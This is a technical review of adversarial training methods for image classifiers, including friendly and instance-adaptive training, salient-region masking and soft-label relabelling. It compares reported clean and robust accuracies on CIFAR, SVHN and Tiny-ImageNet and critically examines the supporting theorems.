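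Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training. Among all the perturbed versions x′ of an image that the network misclassifies by at least a margin ρ, it looks for the one with the smallest loss:

minimise ℓ(f(x′), y) subject to ℓ(f(x′), y) − minₖ ℓ(f(x′), k) ≥ ρ

If the network classifies every version correctly, training uses the version with the largest loss, as usual. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD and checks the network's prediction before each step. Once the prediction is wrong, PGD takes τ further steps and stops. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the number of steps as

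t = min(t_first + τ, T)

where t_first is the step at which the network first errs and T is the maximum number of steps. Setting τ = T restores ordinary PGD.

The cat near the decision boundary, from the three-image batch in the previous section, shows the difference. The probabilities in the table are invented. PGD starts from the clean image. Each step is 0.8/255, a tenth of the radius, as in some experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

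| PGD steps | Largest change to a colour value | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 3.2/255 | 46% | 36% |
| 5 | 4.0/255 | 41% | 42% |
| 6 | 4.8/255 | 39% | 43% |
| 10 | 8.0/255 | 35% | 45% |

Fixed-radius PGD trains the network on the image in the last row. Friendly training stops at step 5 if τ = 0 and at step 6 if τ = 1. The loss at step 5 is 0.89, compared with 1.05 for fixed-radius PGD, so the cat's influence on the weights hardly changes. But the perturbation is only half as large, which also halves the maximum label noise it can add. Friendly training runs all ten steps on the clear ship in the same batch, so the ship gets the full perturbation.

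Friendly training stops perturbing an image once the network misclassifies it, whether or not the image still matches its label. Early in training, this takes very few steps for most images, and the average number of steps grows as the network becomes more robust. The method is therefore also a curriculum that starts with weak attacks, and any benefit may come from that rather than from better labels. Zhang and colleagues justify the method by showing that full PGD mixes the internal features of two classes in a small network, which is not evidence about what people see in the images.

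With τ = 0, images that the network already misclassifies get no perturbation. In the experiment behind MART, leaving such images unperturbed made a network much less robust, which may be why τ = 0 gave lower robust accuracy than τ = 1. Beyond τ = 2, robust accuracy levelled off while clean accuracy kept falling.

### A separate radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a radius for every training image and adjust it in each epoch:

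1. **Try a larger radius.** PGD attacks the image with its stored radius plus 1.9/255. If the network still classifies the image correctly, this becomes the new target.
2. **Try the stored radius.** If the first attack succeeds, PGD repeats the attack at the stored radius. If the network now classifies the image correctly, the radius stays as it is.
3. **Reduce the radius.** If the second attack also succeeds, the target is the stored radius minus 1.9/255.
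4. **Smooth the change.** The stored radius moves a tenth of the way to the target, so it changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch.

On the CIFAR datasets, every image keeps a radius of 8/255 for the first five or ten epochs, because an untrained network would misclassify nearly everything and the radii would shrink too quickly. If the network then stopped changing, the cat's radius would fall to just below 4/255 over about 22 epochs and stay there. Instance-adaptive training would settle just before the point where the network errs, whereas friendly training goes just past it.

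The radius can also grow beyond 8/255. On average it converged to about 11/255, so the method perturbs clear images more as well as perturbing ambiguous ones less. Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small radii were ambiguous and visibly turned into another class at 16/255, while images with large radii kept their content. This supports the label-noise account, although the evidence comes from the researchers' own inspection of selected images.

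Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, short for customised adversarial training, also soften the label as the radius grows. Each radius starts at zero, grows by about 1.3/255 whenever an attack fails, and stops at 8/255. The training label becomes

ỹ = (1 − cε) y + cε u

where ε is the image's own radius on a colour scale from 0 to 1, u is a random distribution over the classes and c is 10. At 4/255, the assigned class gets 86% of the label's probability on average, and at 8/255 it gets 72%.

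The reasoning is that a network should not be certain about an image that an attack has pushed to the decision boundary. But an image reaches a large radius only if the network withstands strong attacks on it, so the clearest images get the softest labels. The ambiguous cat, whose radius would settle just below 4/255, gets a label of about 86% "cat", while the clear ship gets only 72% "ship". Matching the true label distribution would require softening the cat's label more than the ship's and moving most of the probability taken from "cat" to "dog".

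### Clean and robust accuracy at 8/255

The table compares friendly and instance-adaptive training with their own baselines. The first row comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which reran friendly training and tested it with AutoAttack.

| Method | Dataset and network | Attack | Clean, baseline → method | Robust, baseline → method |
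|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 81.12% → 84.36% | 48.58% → 48.14% |
| Friendly, with TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-100 | 84.92% → 86.60% | 55.47% → 55.34% |
| Instance-adaptive | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-1000 | 83.20% → 87.26% | 42.36% → 41.16% |
| Instance-adaptive | CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | PGD-1000 | 86.85% → 91.34% | 44.84% → 46.54% |
| Instance-adaptive | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-1000 | 55.11% → 63.90% | 19.91% → 17.11% |
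| Instance-adaptive | CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | PGD-1000 | 59.58% → 68.80% | 25.49% → 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, and robust accuracy fell in all but one. On CIFAR-100, the clean gains were nearly nine points or more. The exception is uncertain, because the same network lost 4.6 points against attacks transferred from an independently trained copy. Its clean accuracy is also slightly uncertain, since two other tables in the paper list it as 90.67%.

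Zhang and colleagues report a small gain in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, from 45.80% to 46.13% under PGD-20. However, their baseline is the original 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, and later work showed how much early stopping could improve the robust accuracy of such networks.

Customised training appears to do far better. Cheng and colleagues report 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under PGD-20 for a wide residual network, against 87.30% and 52.68% for plain adversarial training. These figures are very hard to believe because they would nearly match the CIFAR-10 record, which took 300 million synthetic images. The customised network's accuracy fell to 61.88% under the C&W attack, and Cheng and colleagues note that smoothed labels tend to help more against PGD than against C&W. A second version reached 71.67% under C&W, but its training loss included a C&W term.

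Even taken at face value, these results do not show that smaller perturbations improve robustness. In tests with a VGG-16 network, neither individual perturbation radii nor softened labels significantly raised robust accuracy on their own.

Removing images and perturbing them less had opposite effects on clean and robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues pruned the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, PGD training gained 0.76 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.75 points of clean accuracy. In the AutoAttack comparison, friendly training gained 3.24 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.44 points of robust accuracy. None of these papers compares its method with removing the same images, so the better choice for a given network remains a guess.

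Lowering the radius for all images is a simpler way to gain clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues compared instance-adaptive training with training at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Instance-adaptive training gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any fixed radius on both CIFAR datasets. This is good evidence that how the perturbation is distributed across images matters, though they measured robustness with PGD, which has overstated the robustness of other methods that treat images unequally.

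### Training at larger radii

If perturbations of 8/255 alter the content of some images, perturbations of 16/255 should alter the content of more images. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a 16/255 attack, though its training label is still "frog". They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at both radii with four methods, including adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. GAMA-PGD is a strong gradient-based attack.

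| Training method | Clean, trained at 8 → 16/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.12% → 64.93% | 48.58% → 46.21% | 15.77% → 26.73% |
| Friendly | 84.36% → 75.27% | 48.14% → 47.34% | 15.18% → 22.93% |
| TRADES | 80.53% → 75.30% | 49.42% → 35.12% | 19.27% → 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% → 71.63% | 49.87% → 40.55% | 19.66% → 15.92% |

Training at 16/255 lowered clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 for every method. With plain PGD training, robust accuracy at 16/255 rose by 11 points, but clean accuracy fell by 16. With friendly training, clean accuracy fell by nine points and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by less than one, as one would expect if the method perturbs less the images that a large perturbation would spoil.

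However, altered content cannot be the whole explanation. Even at 16/255, TRADES and AWP became less robust, whereas plain PGD training became more robust despite facing the same conflict between image and label.

The results for friendly training also depend on the setup. Zhang and colleagues found that raising its training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 improved accuracy against 8/255 attacks, from 46.13% to 49.86% under PGD-20. It also lowered clean accuracy from 89.34% to 87.00%. They used a wide network and a weaker attack.

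To make large radii usable, Addepalli and colleagues developed oracle-aligned adversarial training, where the "oracle" is a person's judgment of the image. The radius grows during training from 4/255 to 16/255. Up to 12/255, all images get the usual treatment. Beyond that, training alternates between two kinds of example:

- **Content may have changed.** PGD attacks the image freely. By the end of training, the target combines 80% of the network's prediction on the clean image with 20% of its prediction on a strongly attacked version. If these predictions are 90% frog and 5% deer, and 30% frog and 60% deer, the target is 78% frog and 16% deer.
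- **Content should be unchanged.** The attack includes a penalty on perceptual distance, which compares the internal features of the network for the two images. The target is the prediction on the clean image.

With a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 50.88%, compared with 49.87% for AWP, at nearly the same clean accuracy. With a WRN-34-10, it rose from 56.17% to 58.04%. These are the most credible gains in robustness among the methods discussed here, but smaller or gentler perturbations explain only part of them.

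Switching off both special treatments lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points and accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 8/255 by 0.9 points, but raised accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points. The 0.9-point drop is several times the variation between training runs, so the effect is probably real. An unrelated change to the weight perturbation had just as large an effect. Keeping the radius at 16/255 from the start lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.5 points and accuracy at 8/255 by a further 2.9 points. The gradual schedule therefore matters more than the treatment of altered images. The schedule also perturbs images less, because its radius averages only 8.5/255 over training.

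The radius at which an image's content changes also depends on the image. In examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images changed class at radii that left high-contrast images recognisable. Their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast, which fits their aim of resisting only attacks that leave the content intact.

### Leaving important regions unperturbed

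A different approach is to keep the usual radius but protect the parts of the image that people or networks rely on. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) does this with a mask M that is 1 for important values and 0 elsewhere. Training multiplies each perturbation by the inverse of the mask:

δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

The computed masks come from an adversarially trained network. They contain the smallest set of colour values that accounts for half of the total gradient of the network's output. For CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, the researchers also used hand-drawn outlines of the birds. The test attacks could change the whole image. The table compares the method with plain PGD training under AutoAttack.

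| Dataset and network | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% → 82.34% | 62.14% → 72.40% | 28.40% → 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.85% → 86.07% | 75.96% → 75.73% | 45.52% → 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% → 58.97% | 40.75% → 42.67% | 14.76% → 11.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.39% → 63.93% | 44.17% → 46.74% | 17.23% → 13.00% |
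| Birds, ResNet-50, human masks | 34.63% → 52.28% | 22.19% → 33.74% | 4.59% → 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, computed masks | 34.63% → 57.21% | 22.19% → 31.68% | 4.59% → 1.64% |

Clean accuracy improved throughout, but robust accuracy at 8/255 mostly fell. It rose substantially with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but from a baseline of 28.40%, about 20 points below what Addepalli and colleagues measured for the same kind of network and training. PART, a competing method that instead reduces the perturbation in unimportant regions, gained almost as much with the same network and dataset. Because opposite choices of region helped about equally, the gain probably comes from weakening the training attack in a poorly tuned set-up, and the choice of region probably matters little.

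Human masks gave higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than computed masks, but lower clean accuracy. The computed masks also covered background objects, such as a feeder next to a hummingbird. A network can use a feeder to recognise the species, but an attacker can alter the feeder without changing the bird.

In the same paper's trials, 330 people each looked for perturbations in 50 pictures of birds, which were ten photographs shown unperturbed and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They usually missed the smallest perturbations but identified more than 80% of those at 8/255. The researchers conclude that attacks at small radii are more dangerous, because a human operator might spot the larger ones.

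The result is weak evidence about label noise, because nobody asked the participants which species they saw. People might also overlook a real change of class, since a picture with convincing features of another class may look like an ordinary photograph. Detection was also easier because participants had seen examples of altered pictures beforehand and the images had 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10.

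### Perturbing images towards their label

Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, go further and perturb some images to lower the loss on the assigned label. They argue that ordinary attacks on mislabelled images harm a network, and that reversing the direction limits the damage. For the deer labelled "horse", an attack might lower confidence in "horse" from 10% to 3%, whereas the reverse perturbation might raise it to 40%. The deer's push on the weights would then be 0.60 instead of 0.97, so the network would have less to memorise, although the label would still be wrong.

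A small auxiliary network sets the weight of each direction using six measures, including the image's loss, its margin and the entropy of the prediction. The network is trained on 300 correctly labelled images per class. When Zhou and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, the method perturbed most of those images towards the wrong labels. On the original dataset, it used more ordinary attacks for hard classes than for easy ones, so it does not simply spare difficult images.

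The table shows robust accuracy for a PreActResNet-18, calculated from the published error rates. The attack had ten steps and a radius of 8/255. In the last column, 20% of the training labels were wrong.

| Training method | Original labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| TRADES | 50.7% | 62.6% |
| Both directions combined | 71.4% | 71.5% |

Clean accuracy with the original labels was 85.4% for the combined method and 84.5% for PGD training. In a separate comparison, robust accuracy rose by 5.7 points when the radius varied but no perturbations were reversed, and by 28.9 points when perturbations could be reversed but the radius was constant.

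These robust accuracies are almost certainly too high. According to the table, TRADES gained 12 points when a fifth of its labels were wrong, and a small network trained on those labels beat every RobustBench entry that lists no extra data. Zhou and colleagues took the baseline figures in the first column from another paper, so the two columns may not come from equally strong attacks. The combined method's result is also close to the CIFAR-10 record, and only an evaluation with AutoAttack could show how much of that robustness is real.

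## Does correcting the label work better than removing the example?

Correcting the labels of uncertain images worked better than removing the images in the one study that compared the two directly. Across four datasets, softening the labels of hard images gave about 1.2 points higher robust accuracy than pruning them, and usually higher clean accuracy. It is less clear whether the new labels are more correct. Some of the successful methods only stop training the network to be certain of the assigned label, without estimating what a perturbed image shows.

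### Labels from a first network

The remedy that Dong and colleagues derived from their label-noise theory relabels every adversarial example in five steps:

1. **Train a first network.** This is plain PGD training with one-hot labels.
2. **Soften its output.** For a perturbed image x′, the algorithm applies temperature scaling to the first network's class scores zₖ: f(x′; T)ₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities.
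3. **Mix in the assigned label.** The new label is λ · f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · y, where y is the one-hot label.
4. **Choose T and λ.** The algorithm attacks held-out images with ten steps of PGD and picks the pair that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss.
5. **Train a second network.** It starts from scratch and learns the mixed labels.

In step 4, mixing in the assigned label of a held-out image would reveal the answer, so λ = 0 would always score best. Dong and colleagues therefore replace the one-hot label in this step with the output of a surrogate model, typically the last checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. The surrogate has overfitted the training labels, so its output on a new image can stand in for the hard label. On CIFAR-10, the procedure gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8.

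The method uses cross-entropy because it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the distribution from which the labels come. But the held-out labels come from the clean images. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, the tuning still treats "horse" as correct. T and λ are therefore fitted to how well the first network can predict the original label from the attacked image. That label may not be what a person would see in the image, so the tuning cannot detect the label noise that the method is meant to correct.

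### Three soft labels

The ship, cat and mislabelled deer from the earlier comparison of weighting rules show what the new labels look like. Suppose the first network gives the attacked images the probabilities in the first two rows and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other eight classes. The last two rows use T = 2 and λ = 0.5, fixed settings that Chen and colleagues suggested in 2021 for learning from a robust network.

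| | Ship | Cat | Deer labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, assigned class | 80% | 35% | 3% |
| First network, most probable other class | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| After T = 1.47, assigned class | 58% | 28% | 6% |
| After T = 1.47, other class | 14% | 34% | 62% |
| After mixing with λ = 0.8, assigned class | 67% | 43% | 25% |
| After mixing with λ = 0.8, other class | 11% | 27% | 50% |
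| Fixed settings, assigned class | 71% | 62% | 54% |
| Fixed settings, other class | 8% | 13% | 22% |

For the cat, the temperature lowers the probabilities of both leading classes and raises the combined probability of the eight unlikely ones from 20% to 38%. Mixing then puts "cat" back in first place. For the deer, the tuned settings make "deer" twice as probable as "horse", so they largely correct the annotator's mistake. They would do the same for a horse that an attack had turned into a dog, provided that the first network also classified it as a dog. The fixed settings can't do this, because λ = 0.5 guarantees the assigned class at least half of the probability.

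The correction of the deer is optimistic, since the first network trained on this image with the label "horse" and may have memorised it.

A temperature of 1.47 flattens the output, whereas most robust networks are underconfident on clean images and need sharpening. The attack probably explains the difference, since the first network misclassifies about half of the held-out images under it.

### What the two theorems prove

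Dong and colleagues support both corrections with a theorem, and neither theorem, as they state it, requires any correction at all. Theorem 5.1 concerns an attacked image that the network classifies correctly. It asserts that some temperature T exists for which

TV( f(x′; T), true ) ≤ TV( f(x′), true )

where TV is the total variation distance. T = 1 always satisfies this, because it leaves the output unchanged and makes the two sides equal. Theorem 5.2 makes the same kind of claim about λ for misclassified images whose most probable true class has a probability of at least 50%. There λ = 1, which mixes in nothing, is enough.

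The proof of Theorem 5.1 shows that, at a suitable temperature, the network's softened output is at least as close to the true label distribution as a one-hot label is. The proof uses the temperature at which the network gives the truly most probable class its exact probability, p. The other classes then share 1 − p under both distributions, so the output is at most 1 − p away from the truth, while a one-hot label is at least 1 − p away. If the image is ambiguous, the softened output is strictly closer, because it gives every class some probability.

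The proof does not show that temperature scaling improves on the network's raw output. Suppose the truth is 51% cat and 49% dog, and the network gives 55% to cat, 41% to dog and 0.5% to each of the other eight classes. Its distance from the truth is 0.08. The temperature in the proof, about 1.23, lowers cat to 51% but raises the other eight classes to almost 9% in total, and the distance grows to 0.089.

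The proof of Theorem 5.2 does compare the mixed label with the unmixed one, and mixing strictly wins. But it assumes that the assigned class is still the most probable one after the attack, which leaves out label changes, the most serious form of label noise. For the cat in the batch, suppose the truth is 60% cat and 40% dog. The four possible labels are at these distances from it:

| Label | Distance from the truth |
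|---|---|
| One-hot "cat" | 0.40 |
| Raw output of the first network | 0.25 |
| Raw output mixed at λ = 0.62, as in the proof | 0.12 |
| Tuned settings, T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 | 0.30 |

The tuned label beats the one-hot label here but not the raw output, because T or λ can differ for each image in both theorems, while the algorithm uses one pair for the whole dataset. To justify using one pair, Dong and colleagues tested their blended CIFAR-10 images, for which they know the true label distribution approximately. The best T for correctly classified images mostly lay between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best λ for misclassified images between 0.5 and 0.7. They consider these ranges narrow enough to use the same values for every image. The range of λ is narrow, but the range of T is not, since a temperature of 0.5 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, while 1.5 turns them into 1.6 to 1.

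### Results on the three datasets

The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with PGD at 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack. "Fixed" means T = 2 and λ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Labels | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fixed | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% | 85.49% |
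| CIFAR-10 | Soft, tuned | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% | 84.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fixed | 25.77% | 23.58% | 57.24% | 60.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, tuned | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% | 59.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.72% | 47.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft, fixed | 17.86% | 17.18% | 47.73% | 48.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft, tuned | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.46% | 47.56% |

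At the last checkpoint, tuned soft labels gained 7.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of this gain came from avoiding overfitting, which early stopping would also have done. At the best checkpoint, the gains were 1.7, 1.6 and 1.1 points. Tuning contributed only 0.3 to 0.6 points of these, and the fixed settings contributed the rest. Tuning helped more at the last checkpoint, where it nearly closed the gap that the fixed settings had left.

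Even the 1.7-point gain is somewhat uncertain. In their paper on removing images, the same three researchers report 48.12% for plain PGD training of the same kind of network, 0.77 points higher than the baseline here. Measured from the higher figure, the gain shrinks to 0.9 points, still well above the 0.12 points they got from removing 20% of the images. Relabelling also raised clean accuracy by about 1.5 points on both CIFAR datasets but lowered it slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

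On CIFAR-10, the gain from soft labels at the best checkpoint was similar across networks, at 2.1 points for a VGG-19, 1.6 for a WRN-28-5 and 1.9 for a WRN-34-10, whereas removing images helped less as networks got deeper. The gain was also 1.8 points under Square Attack and 2.0 under RayS, which use no gradients, so the soft labels do not merely make PGD less effective. With TRADES, however, the gain was only 0.25 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.35.

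Correcting the labels requires training another network first. This takes its own 160 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and roughly doubles the computing time, although one first network can serve any number of later ones. Getting its outputs adds little computation, since ten-step PGD already requires many more passes through the second network, and the last checkpoint of the first run can act as the surrogate. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. A WRN-28-5 trained without corrected labels reached 49.85%, more than the PreActResNet-18 trained with them, and it has fewer weights but needs more computation per image.

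### Labels from the network in training

Other methods avoid the first training run by taking soft labels from the network's earlier predictions. Temporal ensembling, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues adapted to adversarial training, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. If the prediction switches between "cat" and "dog" from epoch to epoch, the average stays split between them, so a late jump to 100% "cat" increases the loss. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the method reached 26.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and 56.45% on clean images, compared with 26.36% and 58.80% for the tuned labels of Dong and colleagues.

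Wu and colleagues average the network's weights instead, in a method they call annealing self-distillation rectification. After every update, the averaged network keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the network in training. Its prediction for an image is softened by a temperature and mixed with the assigned class to make the soft label. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, and the prediction's share of the label, λ, rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The averaged network is less accurate early in training, so the labels start out softer and give more weight to the assigned class.

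If the averaged network prefers a wrong class, the method lowers λ for that image by the difference in probability:

λᵢ = λ − (probability of the predicted class − probability of the assigned class)

with 0 as the minimum. For the mislabelled deer, with 85% "deer" and 3% "horse", this reduces a λ of 0.95 to 0.13, and the final label is 87% "horse". The assigned class always keeps the highest probability. Annotation errors therefore survive, and the more clearly the averaged network contradicts a label, the closer the method moves to the original one-hot target.

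The averaged network also looks only at the clean image. Wu and colleagues argue that all versions of an image within the permitted radius should share one target, because robust networks respond similarly to clean and attacked images. The soft label can thus reflect a clean picture's ambiguity but not anything the attack adds. If noise from the perturbation were the main problem, this method should help much less than the one that labels each attacked image. Yet its gains are similar, as the results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack show:

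| Dataset | Training method | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.52% → 82.41% | 48.81% → 50.38% | 43.19% → 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.95% → 83.40% | 50.10% → 51.02% | 48.17% → 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 55.81% → 56.10% | 24.95% → 26.87% | 19.66% → 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.37% → 56.54% | 24.71% → 26.42% | 23.78% → 25.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 45.87% → 48.19% | 18.06% → 19.46% | 15.86% → 18.83% |
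| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 48.49% → 51.82% | 17.35% → 19.17% | 16.40% → 18.86% |

The best checkpoint gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points. Overfitting was still stronger than with Dong and colleagues' tuned labels. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 0.25 points with the tuned labels.

Part of the benefit doesn't require relabelling. Testing the averaged network after training with one-hot labels gave 49.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a gain of 1.12 points. When Wu and colleagues added their soft labels to a ResNet-18 that already used weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, robust accuracy rose by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. For a WRN-34-10, the increases were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. Clean accuracy fell in five of these six cases. Their headline result of 28.50%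 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 includes both extra techniques, so 26.87% is the figure to compare with Dong and colleagues' 26.36%.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, combine the two ideas. Their self-guided label refinement blends the current network's outputs for the clean and attacked images, keeps a running average of these blended predictions, and replaces part of the one-hot label with that average. They chose an average because the network grows more confident in both its wrong and right answers late in training, so its earlier predictions are better calibrated. The method needs no teacher and uses two forward passes per training iteration, compared with three or four for the distillation methods they list. They report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a gap of only 0.4 points caused by overfitting. They don't name the attack in their summary of these results, so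 the results can't be compared with the AutoAttack figures.

The paper also offers a new argument that adversarial training memorises noisy labels. In ordinary training on clean data, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero as the network fits its data. In adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18, the gradient stayed roughly constant until the learning rate dropped, then grew until the end of training, as it does in ordinary training with many wrong labels. However, correctly labelled images that the network can only memorise could produce the same growth. Yu and colleagues also prove that a suitable soft label can reduce how much label information the weights store. The soft label in their proof is a mixture of the original label and a uniform distribution, so the proof supports plain label smoothing as much as their own method.

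### Smoothing compared with pruning

Lee and colleagues use the simplest soft labels and make the most direct comparison with removal. They record how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs and rescale this difficulty to a value s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. From then on, the assigned class gets the probability

1 − (1 − λ) s

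and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.5, their main setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label. An image of medium difficulty gets 75% for its assigned class and 2.8% for each of the other nine, and the hardest gets 50% and 5.6%. They call this difficulty-proportional label smoothing.

They compared label correction with pruning the hardest 10% of the images and with uniform smoothing, which softens all labels equally and by about the same average amount as the correction. All methods continued from epoch 90 of the same WRN-28-10 training schedule. The table gives the change from plain training in percentage points, with robust accuracy measured by A³ at 8/255.

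| Dataset and training | Robust, pruning | Robust, uniform smoothing | Robust, by difficulty | Clean, pruning | Clean, by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | +0.76 | +0.19 | +2.23 | −0.75 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | +0.56 | −0.06 | +1.11 | −1.59 | −0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | +0.69 | +0.31 | +1.97 | −0.60 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | +0.96 | −0.22 | +1.63 | −0.17 | +2.54 |
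| SVHN, PGD | +5.67 | +3.24 | +6.81 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| SVHN, TRADES | +0.33 | −1.09 | +1.59 | −0.30 | +0.49 |
| STL-10, PGD | +0.03 | −1.07 | +1.63 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| STL-10, TRADES | +1.75 | +0.83 | +2.90 | −1.01 | −0.77 |

Smoothing by difficulty gave higher robust accuracy than pruning in all eight comparisons, by a median of 1.2 points, and higher clean accuracy in seven. Uniform smoothing helped in four cases and hurt in four. Which labels the method softens evidently matters more than how much it softens them overall.

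The comparison is slightly biased towards smoothing, because Lee and colleagues adjusted λ to the dataset and training method but always pruned 10%. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, though, pruning about 20% worked better than pruning 10%, and smoothing still beat it by 0.67 points of robust accuracy and 2.43 points of clean accuracy. The result doesn't depend on one value of λ either. Robust accuracy was 53.17% at λ = 0.7, 54.29% at 0.3 and 53.92% at 0.1, though clean accuracy fell to 85.20% at 0.1.

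Smoothing also did better than using the same difficulty scores to reduce the weight of hard images, by 0.83 points with PGD training and 0.31 with TRADES. This is because smoothing changes where the loss reaches its minimum. Halving the weight of the hardest image halves its gradient, but the gradient still pushes confidence towards 100%, so the network can still memorise the image, only more slowly. With a soft label of 50%, the gradient stops raising confidence at 50%. Early in training, when confidence is low, the network still learns from the image, which it could not do if the image had been pruned. Consistent with this explanation, the training curves show that the smoothed network fitted the hardest fifth of the images less closely and that its robust test accuracy rose.

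With PGD training, robust accuracy rose by 1.0 points on the five easier CIFAR-10 classes and by 3.5 points on the five harder ones, so class imbalance, which might explain the gains from pruning, does not explain these gains.

Avoiding the memorisation of unlearnable images cannot fully explain the benefit of smoothing either. At a radius of 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable and pruning does harm, smoothing still gained 1.47 points with PGD training and 0.50 with TRADES. It must therefore also help on images that the network could learn robustly, perhaps by letting the network keep features that several classes share.

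These labels treat all the other classes alike, so a cat that resembles a dog gets as much probability for "truck" as for "dog". If soft labels worked mainly by matching the true label distribution, methods that distinguish between the other classes should have a clear advantage. Lee and colleagues compared several such methods on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training uses a running average of predictions as the label, much like temporal ensembling. The distillation method of Chen and colleagues learns from both a robust and an ordinary network, and also averages the weights.

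| Method | Clean | Robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 52.84% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 52.94% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28% | 53.49% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 86.17% | 53.98% |
| Smoothing by difficulty with weight averaging | 87.14% | 55.91% |

The methods with more informative labels had no advantage in robust accuracy, but distillation had the highest clean accuracy. The differences are small, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The figures for the plain method also match those from the 110-epoch runs exactly, although the other methods were trained for 200 epochs.

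A cleaner test would shuffle the probabilities that Dong and colleagues' soft labels give to the unassigned classes, so that the cat's 27% for "dog" might go to "truck". This would remove only the information about the other classes and leave the confidence in the assigned class unchanged. If robust accuracy did not fall, relabelling would be working by limiting confidence rather than by correcting the label.

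### When soft labels fail

Soft labels can make a network look more robust than it is. With PGD training on SVHN, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under A³ rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking, even though they used soft labels only for the weight update and one-hot labels for the attack. They saw nothing similar on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gain under RayS was real, at 1.0 points, though about half the gain under A³.

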